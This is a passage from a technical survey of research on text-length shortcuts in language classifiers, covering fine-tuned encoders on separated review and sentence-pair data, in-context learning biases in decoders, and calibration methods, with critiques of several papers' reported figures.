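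The program then tested every pattern on the 5,000 examples. It kept those that predicted a label with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both in 70% of the examples and in the remaining 30%. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of a label are three times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent. From these, Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten patterns that scored well on a combination of strength, frequency and precision. Three involved words shared by the two sentences, six involved negations and words like "always", and one was the length pattern.

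This established only correlations in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and checked whether the models chose a pattern's associated label too often when the pattern was present but that label was wrong. Both models did so for all ten patterns. This test resembles a comparison of errors by length.

For the causal test, GPT-4o edited examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The program reran the code to confirm that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B then judged the relation without being told what it should be. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again. A person checked 100 accepted edits from MultiNLI and a dataset of online comments, and 94 had clearly kept the right label.

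Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same patterns confirmed in all three training runs. The length pattern was among the six that both models used. It occurs in 9.1% of the neutral pairs, and 60% of the pairs that have it are neutral, for an odds ratio of 3.26. Removing it from 93 pairs lowered the probability of "neutral" by an average of 11.1 points, compared with 7.9 points for negation in the hypothesis, a well-known shortcut.

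This is fairly strong evidence that relative length, or something closely tied to it, affected the answers. The 11.1 points probably overstate the effect of length alone, because shortening a hypothesis also changes its wording, and when a pair contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

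The pattern that failed the test for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But the models may well have used this pattern too. The test used only 27 examples, and the average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns they confirmed for BERT.

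For sentiment, they applied the method to IMDB and to SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews. It selected ten patterns for each dataset, all based on words or phrases such as "terrible" and "superb". They had enough examples to test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2, and confirmed none. The average changes were only 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. BERT evidently did not depend on any one of these expressions when the rest of the review conveyed the same opinion. These results come from one training run of one model.

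The result is limited evidence about length in sentiment data, because none of the tested patterns involved length. The selection favoured strong cues and could easily have discarded a mild length correlation. For example, if a length cut-off is right for 54% of the reviews in each class, roughly what the Amazon overlap allows, its odds ratio is (54/46)², or about 1.4, which is below the required minimum of 1.5. All ten word patterns selected for IMDB had odds ratios above 4.

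Ravuru and Srivastava did find a link with length when they applied the first part of the method to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers for testing reward models. In the Focus part, answers of more than 300 words had 6.39 times the odds of being rejected, and in the Ties part, answers much longer than the question had twice the odds. They say that the method "recovers known reward-model biases", but they tested no reward model on these data, so they found only correlations between length and rejection. These correlations are also the reverse of the traditional bias towards long answers. A reward model that penalised length could score better on these parts of the test without judging the content of the answers any better.

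## Fine-tuning on data where length predicts the label

Two controlled studies measured how models respond when text length correlates with the label in their training data. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues studied the fairly weak correlations that already exist in datasets of sentence pairs. In 2022, Baillargeon and Lamontagne created much stronger ones in review data by removing some reviews. Both studies used earlier encoder models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a small output layer uses to pick the label. Most current language models, including Llama, are decoders, which learn to predict the next token.

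### Reviews separated by length

Baillargeon and Lamontagne split the Yelp reviews as they had the Amazon ones, but at 127 tokens instead of 92. They tested on both the reversed set of long positive and short negative reviews and a matched set, which has short positive and long negative reviews like the training data.

| RoBERTa's training data | Unmodified test set | Matched test set | Reversed test set |
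|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all reviews | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Amazon, separated by length | 53.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yelp, all reviews | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Yelp, separated by length | 56.0% | 100% | 0% |

After training on the separated reviews, RoBERTa scored exactly what a program that only counts tokens would score. Even its 100% on the matched sets is suspicious, because a model that used the words would sometimes misjudge ambiguous or sarcastic reviews. The ordinary model got about 5% of the matched Amazon reviews wrong. A developer whose training and test reviews had the same skew would see only the 100% and might conclude that this model was better than the ordinary one.

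RoBERTa can also learn a length rule that is wrong for slightly more than half of the unmodified test set. Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment on QNLI, in which a program decides whether a sentence answers a question. They kept pairs labelled "yes" only if they had at most 48 tokens, and pairs labelled "no" only if they were longer. RoBERTa again scored 100% on test pairs that followed this rule and 0% on pairs that followed the reverse rule. On the unmodified test set it scored 46.3%.

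For MultiNLI, which has three labels, they gave each label its own range of lengths. RoBERTa scored 100% on the matched pairs and, according to the paper, 13.3% on the reversed ones. The 13.3% is probably a mistake. About a third of the test pairs should be matched, so 13.3% on the rest would give an overall score of about 42%. The paper reports 34.1%, which would fit a score of about 1% on the reversed pairs.

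Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022), in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, tested length reliance directly by changing the length of individual reviews. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. They separated the Amazon reviews in much the same way, and the LSTM got only 7.0% of the reversed reviews right. When they truncated the long positive reviews and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text, accuracy on the same reviews rose to 90.4%, so at least 83% of the answers must have changed.

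The edits themselves did little damage, since an LSTM trained on all the reviews scored 94.1% before the edits and 92.8% after. This is strong evidence that the LSTM relied on length, but not that it could also judge sentiment, because a program that only counted words would also have done well after the edits.

The LSTM trained on all the reviews has the same three scores as RoBERTa in the later study (94.7%, 95.1% and 94.1%), even though the test sets were split at slightly different lengths, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. An error would not affect the main result, because the fall to 7.0% and the recovery to 90.4% come from the other LSTM.

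### Partly overlapping lengths

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained RoBERTa on less extreme versions of the data. They kept positive reviews up to a maximum length and negative reviews from a lower minimum length, so both classes occurred between the two limits. The table gives the result of a single training run for each version.

| Training data | Length overlap | Positive reviews kept | Negative reviews kept | Unmodified test | Matched test | Reversed test |
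|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | All | All | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Amazon | 80% | Up to 200 tokens | From 40 tokens | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Amazon | 50% | Up to 125 | From 60 | 70% | 98% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | Up to 85 | From 70 | 60% | 99% | 15% |
| Amazon | 0% | Up to 80 | From 80 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Yelp | 88% | All | All | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Yelp | 80% | Up to 360 | From 30 | 94% | 99% | 89% |
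| Yelp | 50% | Up to 230 | From 90 | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| Yelp | 25% | Up to 150 | From 100 | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| Yelp | 0% | Up to 125 | From 125 | 56% | 100% | 0% |

As the overlap shrinks, accuracy rises slightly on the matched reviews and collapses on the reversed ones. A shortage of training data does not explain the collapse. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also removed the reviews outside the mixed range of lengths, which left even fewer examples, and RoBERTa again scored about 95% on the unmodified Amazon test set.

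In the 50% rows, RoBERTa may have relied entirely on length for some reviews and hardly at all for others, rather than giving length and wording about equal weight in each. In the Amazon version with 50% overlap, every training review under 60 tokens is positive and every one over 125 is negative, so a model needs the words only for reviews in between. A model that used the words in this middle range and length everywhere else would get most reversed reviews in the range right and all the others wrong.

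The Amazon version with 25% overlap fits this explanation. Its training data contain no positive review longer than 85 tokens, while the positive reviews in the reversed test set all have about 92 or more. The model described above would get all of those wrong and would be right only about negative reviews of roughly 70 to 92 tokens, which could plausibly make up the 15%. Accuracy by length within the reversed set would settle the question, but Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not report it.

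In the rows with all the reviews, which represent natural data, the matched and reversed scores differ by only about one percentage point. Even that difference may not reflect a length bias, since long positive reviews may contain more criticism and so be harder to classify. The ordinary correlation between length and label in Amazon and Yelp reviews therefore seems to have had little effect on RoBERTa when it was tested on the same kind of reviews.

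The 80% rows are a poor guide to a natural dataset with 80% overlap. In the trimmed Amazon data, every review over 200 tokens is negative, so length perfectly predicts the label for those reviews. In natural data, long reviews might be 60% or 70% negative, so a model would benefit much less from relying on length and ignoring the words.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that such gradual differences are harder to learn. Baillargeon and colleagues generated sequences of random numbers, so only length could reveal the class, and drew the lengths for each class from a bell curve. They trained LSTMs on sets of 10,000 sequences. The last column of the table gives the best accuracy possible from length alone, which is 1 minus half the overlap between the two curves.

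| Length overlap | LSTM's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 60% |
| 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

At 80% overlap, the LSTM barely used length, although length was the only thing to learn. The average lengths were 10 and 11, and a larger model trained on millions of examples might well learn to use that difference.

In some natural datasets, length correlates with the label much more strongly than in Amazon or Yelp. In the Urdu news corpus that Haroon used, fake articles are more than three times as long as real ones. To check how much this helps, Haroon cut every article to 50 words before training and testing. Accuracy within the corpus fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so the model could do nearly as well with most of the length difference gone. The original model may still have used length, since a model can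 rely on length even when other cues would be enough. Haroon did not test the model trained on shortened articles on the second Urdu corpus, which would have been more informative.

Other results from the same study weaken the case that length caused the failure in Urdu. A model trained on tweets labelled for irony, where both classes average about 14 words, gave nearly all posts from an online forum the same label. Haroon attributes this to the forum posts being longer than the tweets. But length could not have predicted irony in the training data, so a model can give nearly every example in a new dataset the same label without having learned a length rule.

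### Other encoders and parts of the network

Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained four encoders on the separated Yelp reviews to check whether the problem was specific to one model. They used RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large, Electra (which is pretrained differently) and BigBird (which can read longer texts). All four scored 100% on the matched reviews and 56 to 58% on the unmodified test set.

The paper gives their scores on the reversed reviews as 0.001% to 0.023%, but 0.001% of even the whole Yelp test set, which has 38,000 reviews, is less than one review. The numbers are probably proportions, which would make the scores 0.1% for RoBERTa-base, 0.5% for RoBERTa-large, 1.6% for BigBird and 2.3% for Electra. This would also account for most of the small differences in their scores on the unmodified test set. Either way, neither a larger network nor a different pretraining method gave much protection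 against the length shortcut.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne then tried to find which part of RoBERTa learns the rule. They divided it into the embedding layer, which turns each token and its position into numbers; the encoder, whose 12 layers combine information from across the text; and the output layer. They trained each part in isolation on separated reviews.

| Part trained | Unmodified test set | Matched test set | Reversed test set |
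|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Output layer | 77% | 98% | 51% |

When only the embedding layer was trained, the model scored 55% on the reversed reviews and about the same on the matched ones. It had learned almost nothing about either length or sentiment, so the 55% isn't evidence that it resisted the shortcut. Training only the encoder was enough for the model to learn to classify by length alone.

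The output layer's score of 51% on the reversed reviews is too high for a model using only length, and the 47-point difference between its scores on the two test sets is too large for a model using only sentiment. It must therefore have used information about both, or about things closely tied to them. If the encoder kept its pretrained parameters, it already provided that information, and fine-tuning did not need to teach RoBERTa to measure length from scratch.

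The experiment does not show where the length information came from or which of the 12 layers matter. The encoder could have obtained this information from the embeddings, which still indicated each token's position even when they stayed fixed. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) located a related ability more precisely, finding that the output of the second layer's attention mechanism closely tracked how many tokens a language model had generated so far. But tracking the length of an answer may involve different mechanisms from registering the length of a review.

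### Pairs of sentences

Jiang and colleagues measured the length difference within a pair relative to the shorter text:

relative length difference = |*L*₁ − *L*₂| / min(*L*₁, *L*₂),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of words. For the two questions about Python and Java, with 7 and 17 words, it is 10/7, or about 1.4. Dividing by the shorter length makes a difference of ten words count for more between short questions than between long paragraphs.

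They divided the Quora question pairs into four groups by this measure. Pairs with the largest differences were clearly less likely to be duplicates (questions with the same meaning).

| Relative length difference | Pairs in the test set | Share of duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 9,836 | 41% |
| Second group | 8,890 | 45% |
| Third group | 11,133 | 38% |
| Largest | 10,571 | 24% |

Most pairs in every group are not duplicates, so a classifier given only a pair's group would always answer "not a duplicate" and be right 63% of the time. The length difference can still help a model with close cases, but it is a much weaker cue than length is in the trimmed review data.

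To test whether models used it, Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates from the first three groups and non-duplicates from the last until 37% of the pairs in every group were duplicates. This left 34,830 of the 40,430 test pairs. They tested four models trained on the original data. MatchPyramid treats the word-by-word similarities between two texts as an image, BiMPM and ESIM are built on LSTMs, and the fourth model is a tiny, two-layer version of BERT. The table's accuracy on the removed pairs was calculated from the other two scores.

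| Model | All Quora test pairs | Balanced test pairs | Removed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid | 70.2% | 68.7% | 80% |
| BiMPM | 81.5% | 80.9% | 85% |
| ESIM | 82.2% | 81.4% | 87% |
| BERT (tiny) | 83.5% | 82.6% | 89% |

All the models did worse on the balanced test set, but only by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to use the length difference. However, almost two thirds of the pairs they removed were non-duplicates with very different lengths, and many of those may be easy to classify anyway, because a short question and a long, detailed one often differ obviously in content too. Removing easy pairs would lower the score of even a model that ignored length.

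The results on the other three datasets are similarly hard to interpret. On pairs of tweets, the scores fell by less than 0.6 points. The other two involve ranking answers to questions and ranking tweets for a search query. Jiang and colleagues removed the whole group of queries with the largest length differences from these, so the remaining queries may have been harder or easier for unrelated reasons. The scores changed more, and in both directions. On the tweet search, for example, BERT's score fell from 47.1 to 38.2 while ESIM's rose from 14.5 to 17.8.

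They count a fall in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the 14 are doubtful because ESIM and BERT did worse on one measure of answer ranking but better on the other.

They also report that all four models recognised fewer of the true Quora duplicates as the length difference grew. This is closer to a test of length bias, since it measures one class at a time. But duplicates of very different lengths may be harder for any reader to recognise. Biased models should also make fewer mistakes on non-duplicates as the length difference grows, and Jiang and colleagues do not report those mistakes by length.

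### Length information before and after training

Jiang and colleagues then examined whether training makes models encode length more precisely. They trained a small separate network to predict which of six length ranges a sentence belonged to, using the numbers a model computes for that sentence. Guessing at random would be right about 17% of the time if the ranges were equally common. They could not include MatchPyramid because it computes numbers only for pairs of sentences.

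| Model | Before training on the task | After Quora | After tweet pairs | After answer ranking | After tweet search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | 54–57% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 56–58% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT (tiny) | 72.6% | 70.7% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 75.1% |

Even with random parameters, BiMPM and ESIM provided a lot of information about length, probably because each number they produce is the maximum over all the words in the sentence, and a maximum tends to be higher when there are more words. Training increased this information by seven to eleven points in six of the eight cases.

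Before fine-tuning, the pretrained BERT already provided more length information than the other two models did after training. Fine-tuning on Quora and on the tweet pairs slightly reduced the length information in BERT. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps BERT "forget about superficial information", but BERT still provided more length information than the other models on every dataset.

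A model can contain information about length without using it to choose a label. Fine-tuning on Quora reduced the length information in BERT, yet BERT's accuracy fell more than BiMPM's or ESIM's on the balanced Quora pairs. The test also measured information about the length of single sentences, whereas the cue in the data is the difference in length between the two sentences in a pair.

### Retraining on balanced pairs

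Finally, Jiang and colleagues balanced the training data the same way as the test data and retrained the models. The table shows the change in accuracy on Quora, in percentage points.

| Model | All test pairs | Balanced test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid | +6.3 | +7.3 |
| BiMPM | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| ESIM | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| BERT (tiny) | +1.3 | +1.7 |

In each case the result is better on the balanced test pairs, as one would expect if retraining made the models less dependent on length. The two columns differ by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

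The overall gains must have some other cause. The length difference still helps to predict the label in the original test data, so a model that stopped using it should do slightly worse there. But MatchPyramid and BERT did better. MatchPyramid's gain of more than six points is also much larger than the 1.5 points it had lost on the balanced test. On the tweet search, ESIM's score rose from 14.5 to 37.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that length differences and unequal class sizes are more severe in the search data. Chance differences between training runs could also be responsible, and the paper reports only one score for each model.

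### Strong and weak length cues

The two studies give very different impressions of how much fine-tuned models depend on length, largely because length is a much stronger cue in one dataset than in the other. In the separated Amazon reviews, length predicts every training label, while a model that uses the words is right about 95% of the time, so training favours the length rule. On Quora, predicting from length alone is no better than always giving the same answer. A model that uses the words can reach over 80% accuracy there, and also using length can improve it only a little.

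RoBERTa does not always rely on a superficial rule when a grammatical one fits the training labels equally well. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa models on artificial sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial rule, such as whether the sentence has more than a certain number of words. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave opposite answers.

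Warstadt and colleagues compared models pretrained on amounts of text ranging from one million to about 30 billion words. With little pretraining, the models could detect grammatical features but generally relied on superficial ones. Only the standard RoBERTa, which had the most pretraining, relied on grammatical features fairly regularly. These results combine five kinds of superficial rule, so they do not show how strongly the models relied on length alone. The researchers also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that broke the superficial rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the grammatical rule.

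Natural review data contain many such counterexamples, because people write long positive reviews and short negative ones, while the fully separated data contain none. This may be another reason RoBERTa's results hardly differed between matched and reversed reviews after training on all the Amazon data. The comparison is only rough, though, because an "-ing" ending is much easier to detect than a customer's opinion.

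A cue that occurs naturally in a dataset can still matter if it is strong for some of the texts. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed a length pattern in MultiNLI that had a sizeable effect on the pairs containing it, but those pairs are too rare for the pattern to affect a model's overall accuracy much.

### Evidence on decoder models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the overlap experiment on decoders, so it is unknown how small the overlap must be before a model like Llama 3.2 starts to ignore the words of a review. Schoch and Ji come closest by fine-tuning five decoders on 200 examples from the extremes of the length distribution, but they did not vary the overlap during fine-tuning.

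*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* varied the strength of shortcuts other than length and compared BERT with three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. One experiment inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews, never for one-star reviews, always for five-star reviews, and with intermediate probabilities for the ratings in between. BERT correctly predicted the exact star rating for 63% of test reviews with the same pattern, but for only 36% when the pattern was reversed. Larger models were not reliably more robust across the shortcuts, which included writing styles and topics.

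*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations in tasks such as mathematics and answering questions about documents. It tested ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences between answers. The models often, but not always, did worse when the correlation was stronger, and no method was the most robust on every task.

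## Length bias in a base model before fine-tuning

The base model that Krishna and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 3B, leaned towards "positive" for short IMDB reviews. Nobody had trained it to classify reviews, so the preference must come from something else, such as the text it learned to predict or the wording of the prompt.

### From a prompt to a label

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to get a label from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The user places a review in a template, for example between "Input:" and "Sentiment:". The prompt stops after "Sentiment:", so a label is the natural continuation. Any labelled examples come before the review, in the same format.

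The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program looks up the probabilities of the two label words, "Positive" and "Negative", and picks the more probable word. If "Positive" has a probability of 0.06 and "Negative" 0.04, the program labels the review positive, even though other words have a combined probability of 0.90.

Some of those other words may also express an opinion. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, point out that ignoring synonyms of the label words makes the answer look more certain than it was. Also counting the synonyms improved the results of two kinds of model at classifying emotions and toxic comments.

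One number, the log-odds, expresses the comparison between the label words:

*s*(*x*) = log [ *P*("Positive" | *x*) / *P*("Negative" | *x*) ],

where *x* is the whole prompt, including the review. The label is "positive" if *s*(*x*) is above zero. In the example, *s*(*x*) is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Krishna and colleagues instead let the model write an answer and had a larger model judge whether the answer matched the true label. An answer that names neither label should count as wrong under this method, whereas comparing label words always produces one of the two labels.

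### Preferences unrelated to the content

The log-odds can favour one label whatever the review contains. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to choose label words that are common on the web. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

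Later evidence suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. In 45 of the 100 combinations, the model mostly gave the same label whatever the text. It favoured the more frequent word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed clearly in frequency, which is no better than chance. The label the model favoured without any examples in the prompt was a better predictor, matching in 33 of the 45 cases.

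Examples in the prompt can also bias a model toward a label. GPT-3 favoured the most common label among the examples and the label of the last ones. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, a version with 2.7 billion parameters classified nearly 90% of film-review sentences as negative. With one set of four examples, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order.

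Models do not always favor the label of the last example, however. Guo and Yuan gave their five models eight examples that alternated between positive and negative and ended with a negative one. Four of the models, including the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, still labeled 88 to 91% of the SST-2 sentences positive, although only half were. The fifth labeled exactly half positive.

When the prompt lists the possible labels, their order can also affect the model's answer. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that shuffling the list changed 87.9% of ChatGPT's answers on TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations. But *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) found little effect on a Claude 3 model that chose among six emotions. Its accuracy was about 54% with every order tried. According to *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal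 Classifiers?* (2026), most such evidence concerns labels without a natural order, so it may not apply to star ratings.

The subject matter of a dataset can also bias a model towards a label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, random words instead of real texts. With random English words, the model favoured neither "neutral" nor "hate". With random words from a collection of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, even though the jumbled words made no hateful statement. The effect was small for film reviews and much larger for financial statements and poems.

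*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a separate problem. Label length bias concerns the number of tokens in the label, for example "very positive" compared with "good", not the length of the review.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring the preference with an input that has no content and then removing it. With two film reviews as examples, they entered "N/A" in place of a third. GPT-3 should have rated this as 50% positive but rated it as 61.8% positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. For two labels, this amounts to subtracting the log-odds:

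calibrated *s*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*("N/A").

Here *s*("N/A") is log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. A review with log-odds of 0.41 would therefore change from positive to negative, because GPT-3 rated it as less positive than "N/A". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

However, "N/A" is not perfectly neutral, as Fei and colleagues found that calibrating with it left GPT-J too inclined to answer "positive". They instead calibrated with the average result for 20 texts made of random words from the dataset, each as long as the dataset's average text. This raised GPT-J's average score over 24 datasets by 20%, and GPT-3's over a smaller selection by 18%.

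Guo and Yuan compared calibration methods on 45 cases in which a model strongly favoured one label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the average log-odds of all the test texts restored the balance between labels in all 45 cases and accuracy in 36.

These methods make the same correction for every text in a dataset, so they cannot remove a preference that changes with length. A simple model of the log-odds shows why:

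*s*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + *b* + *g*(ℓ),

where *c*(*x*) is the effect of the content, *b* is a constant preference for one label, and *g*(ℓ) is a preference that depends on the length ℓ. Suppose *b* is zero and *g* is +1 for short reviews and −1 for long ones. If the dataset contains equally many of each, the average preference is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The model still favours "positive" for short reviews and "negative" for long ones.

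Fei and colleagues have indirect evidence that *g* is not zero in GPT-J. They took the longest and shortest 10% of texts from each of their 24 datasets and calibrated with random English words. GPT-J classified long texts more accurately when the random texts were long, and short texts more accurately when they were short. The more likely explanation is that the number of words itself shifted the preference between labels. A longer random text should also average out the quirks of individual words, but that would have helped with short inputs too. Fei and colleagues do not report which labels gained as texts became longer, and their prompts contained eight examples, so the result does not explain why Llama 3.2 3B favoured "positive" for short reviews.

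### Possible origins of a length preference

The most obvious explanation is that positive reviews tend to be short. A base model's training text probably includes many reviews next to their star ratings, and a model could predict the ratings slightly better by using length. This would also explain the result on IMDB, where positive reviews are longer, because the model may have learned the link from reviews of products, hotels and restaurants and then applied it to films.

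Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary text and one on text in which positive and negative reviews are equally long. An easier test would be to present the same review as being about a film or a hotel and check whether the effect of length changes. More generally, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes it as an open question whether fine-tuning creates biases or reveals existing ones.

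A model could also show a length bias without having learned anything about length. Suppose its constant preference *b* is +1 towards "positive". A short complaint with little detail might have a content effect of −0.5, for a total of +0.5, so the model would call it positive. A long complaint with a content effect of −3 would total −2, and the model would correctly call it negative. It would call praise positive at any length, so its errors would mostly be on short complaints.

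This explanation is also conjecture, but it fits the preference for "positive" that Zhao and colleagues, and Guo and Yuan, found in other models. It may also fit the results of *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025), where prompted models' overall accuracy was fairly stable across text lengths but their accuracy on negative texts varied, especially on short ones. If the explanation is right, the preference is constant, so calibration should remove most of the length bias.

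A third possibility is that a long review weakens the influence of the instruction. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) tested this idea in *Same Task, More Tokens*, though not on sentiment. They gave five models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as which room a person is in and what kind of floor that room has. When they padded the same questions with other text, from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. Accuracy fell with length even when the padding only repeated the relevant paragraphs.

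Half the correct answers were "true", but as the input grew, some models increasingly answered "false" or gave neither answer. The questions and facts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that added length can shift a model's answers. The distance between the instruction and the answer cannot be the whole reason, because every prompt ended with a reminder to answer true or false. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also found that models followed instructions less well when the input was longer, and suggests that parts of a long text may interfere with one another.

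It is unclear how much of this applies to reviews. Levy and colleagues' shortest inputs were already much longer than 92 tokens, the best cut-off for separating Amazon reviews by length. The explanation may also predict the wrong direction. If a long review weakens the effect of the instruction and the content, the model's constant preference for one label should matter more for long reviews. A model that generally favours "positive" would then do so most for long reviews, but Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite. The explanation works for that model only if its constant preference was for "negative".

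Truncation is the least likely explanation for length bias in Llama 3.2 3B. Truncating a prompt could remove the reviewer's verdict, the instruction or the closing question. But the model accepts about 128,000 tokens, far more than a film review contains, so truncation could happen only if researchers set a much lower limit. No published experiment seems to have tested whether truncation causes a length preference in a base model.

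### Choosing between length and content

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) showed that a model can learn a shortcut from the examples in its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which cue GPT-3 uses when the examples fit two cues equally well. Length was among the cues tested.

For sentiment, Si and colleagues used reviews from IMDB and Yelp, with a cut-off of 40 words between short and long. Their prompts contained 16 examples in which every short review was positive and every long one negative. The labels were 1 and 0, so they did not reveal the task. They then tested the model on long positive and short negative reviews, where sentiment and length point to opposite labels. They did the same for three other tasks, and tested a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.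 The table shows how often each model's answers followed length.

| Task | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Toxicity of comments | 63.4% | 54.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.2% | 25.4% |
| Natural language inference | 52.3% | 27.3% |

Random guessing would follow length 50% of the time. Base GPT-3 followed length moderately more often than that on toxicity and on questions about a passage, and about half the time on inference. For reviews, it almost always used sentiment.

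The base model could detect length to some extent, but length rarely affected its answers when sentiment also fitted the examples. When Si and colleagues replaced the labels with "short" and "long" and added the question "Length?", the model followed length for 69.3% of the reviews. Instructing it to classify by length while keeping the labels 1 and 0 had almost no effect.

This is evidence against a strong length bias in GPT-3's sentiment answers. A model that leaned towards "positive" for short reviews should have made more mistakes on these test reviews. But GPT-3 is far larger than Llama 3.2 3B, and Si and colleagues gave it 16 examples and calibrated its answers. Either its size or this setup could have hidden a length preference that would appear in a smaller model without examples or calibration.

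### Learning a length bias from the prompt

Schoch and Ji studied length alone, with more extreme examples and smaller models. They used seven two-class datasets: SST-2 for sentiment, MRPC and the English part of PAWS-X for paraphrase, and QNLI, RTE, WNLI and HANS for inference. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B and GPT-Neo 2.7B.

Each prompt contained 16 examples, the eight shortest from one class and the eight longest from the other. Schoch and Ji also tested prompts with the classes reversed and, for comparison, prompts with randomly chosen examples. They measured each class's accuracy in their six length bins and averaged the results over four runs. On PAWS-X, the short paraphrase pairs averaged 28 tokens and the long non-paraphrase pairs 84, including the wording of the prompt. These figures are the total length of a pair, not the difference in length between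 its two sentences.

Both classes in the PAWS-X test data average 58.63 tokens, so total length does not help tell them apart. The models still did worse on texts whose length did not match the prompt's examples of their class. For instance, if the paraphrases in the prompt were short, the models were less accurate on long paraphrases. The same pattern appeared on HANS, a set of inference pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words.

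Schoch and Ji then varied the number of examples from 2 to 32, using Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and usually grew as they added more. Meanwhile, the difference in length between the classes shrank, because they had to include texts with less extreme lengths. On QNLI, the difference fell from 213 tokens with two examples to 143 with 32. They conclude that the number of examples is a key factor.

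Schoch and Ji compared four versions of OPT, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found that whether larger models were more or less biased depended on the dataset. They expect their results to hold for models above 8 billion parameters, but did not test any.

To find out how small a length difference could matter, the researchers drew examples from larger portions of each class instead of only the extremes. The paper gives these portions as 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75%, but the average lengths it reports fit 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows the difference between the classes when the non-entailed or non-paraphrase examples were the long ones.

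| Source of the examples | HANS | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 most extreme texts | 14 tokens | 55 tokens |
| Shortest and longest 25% | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Shortest and longest 50% | 3.9 | 18.3 |
| Shortest and longest 75% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Llama 3 showed a length bias at every level of length difference between classes, but a smaller one when the difference was smaller. Schoch and Ji say the smallest difference, on HANS, was about three tokens, but the averages they report differ by 2.3 tokens, or 1.6 with the classes reversed.

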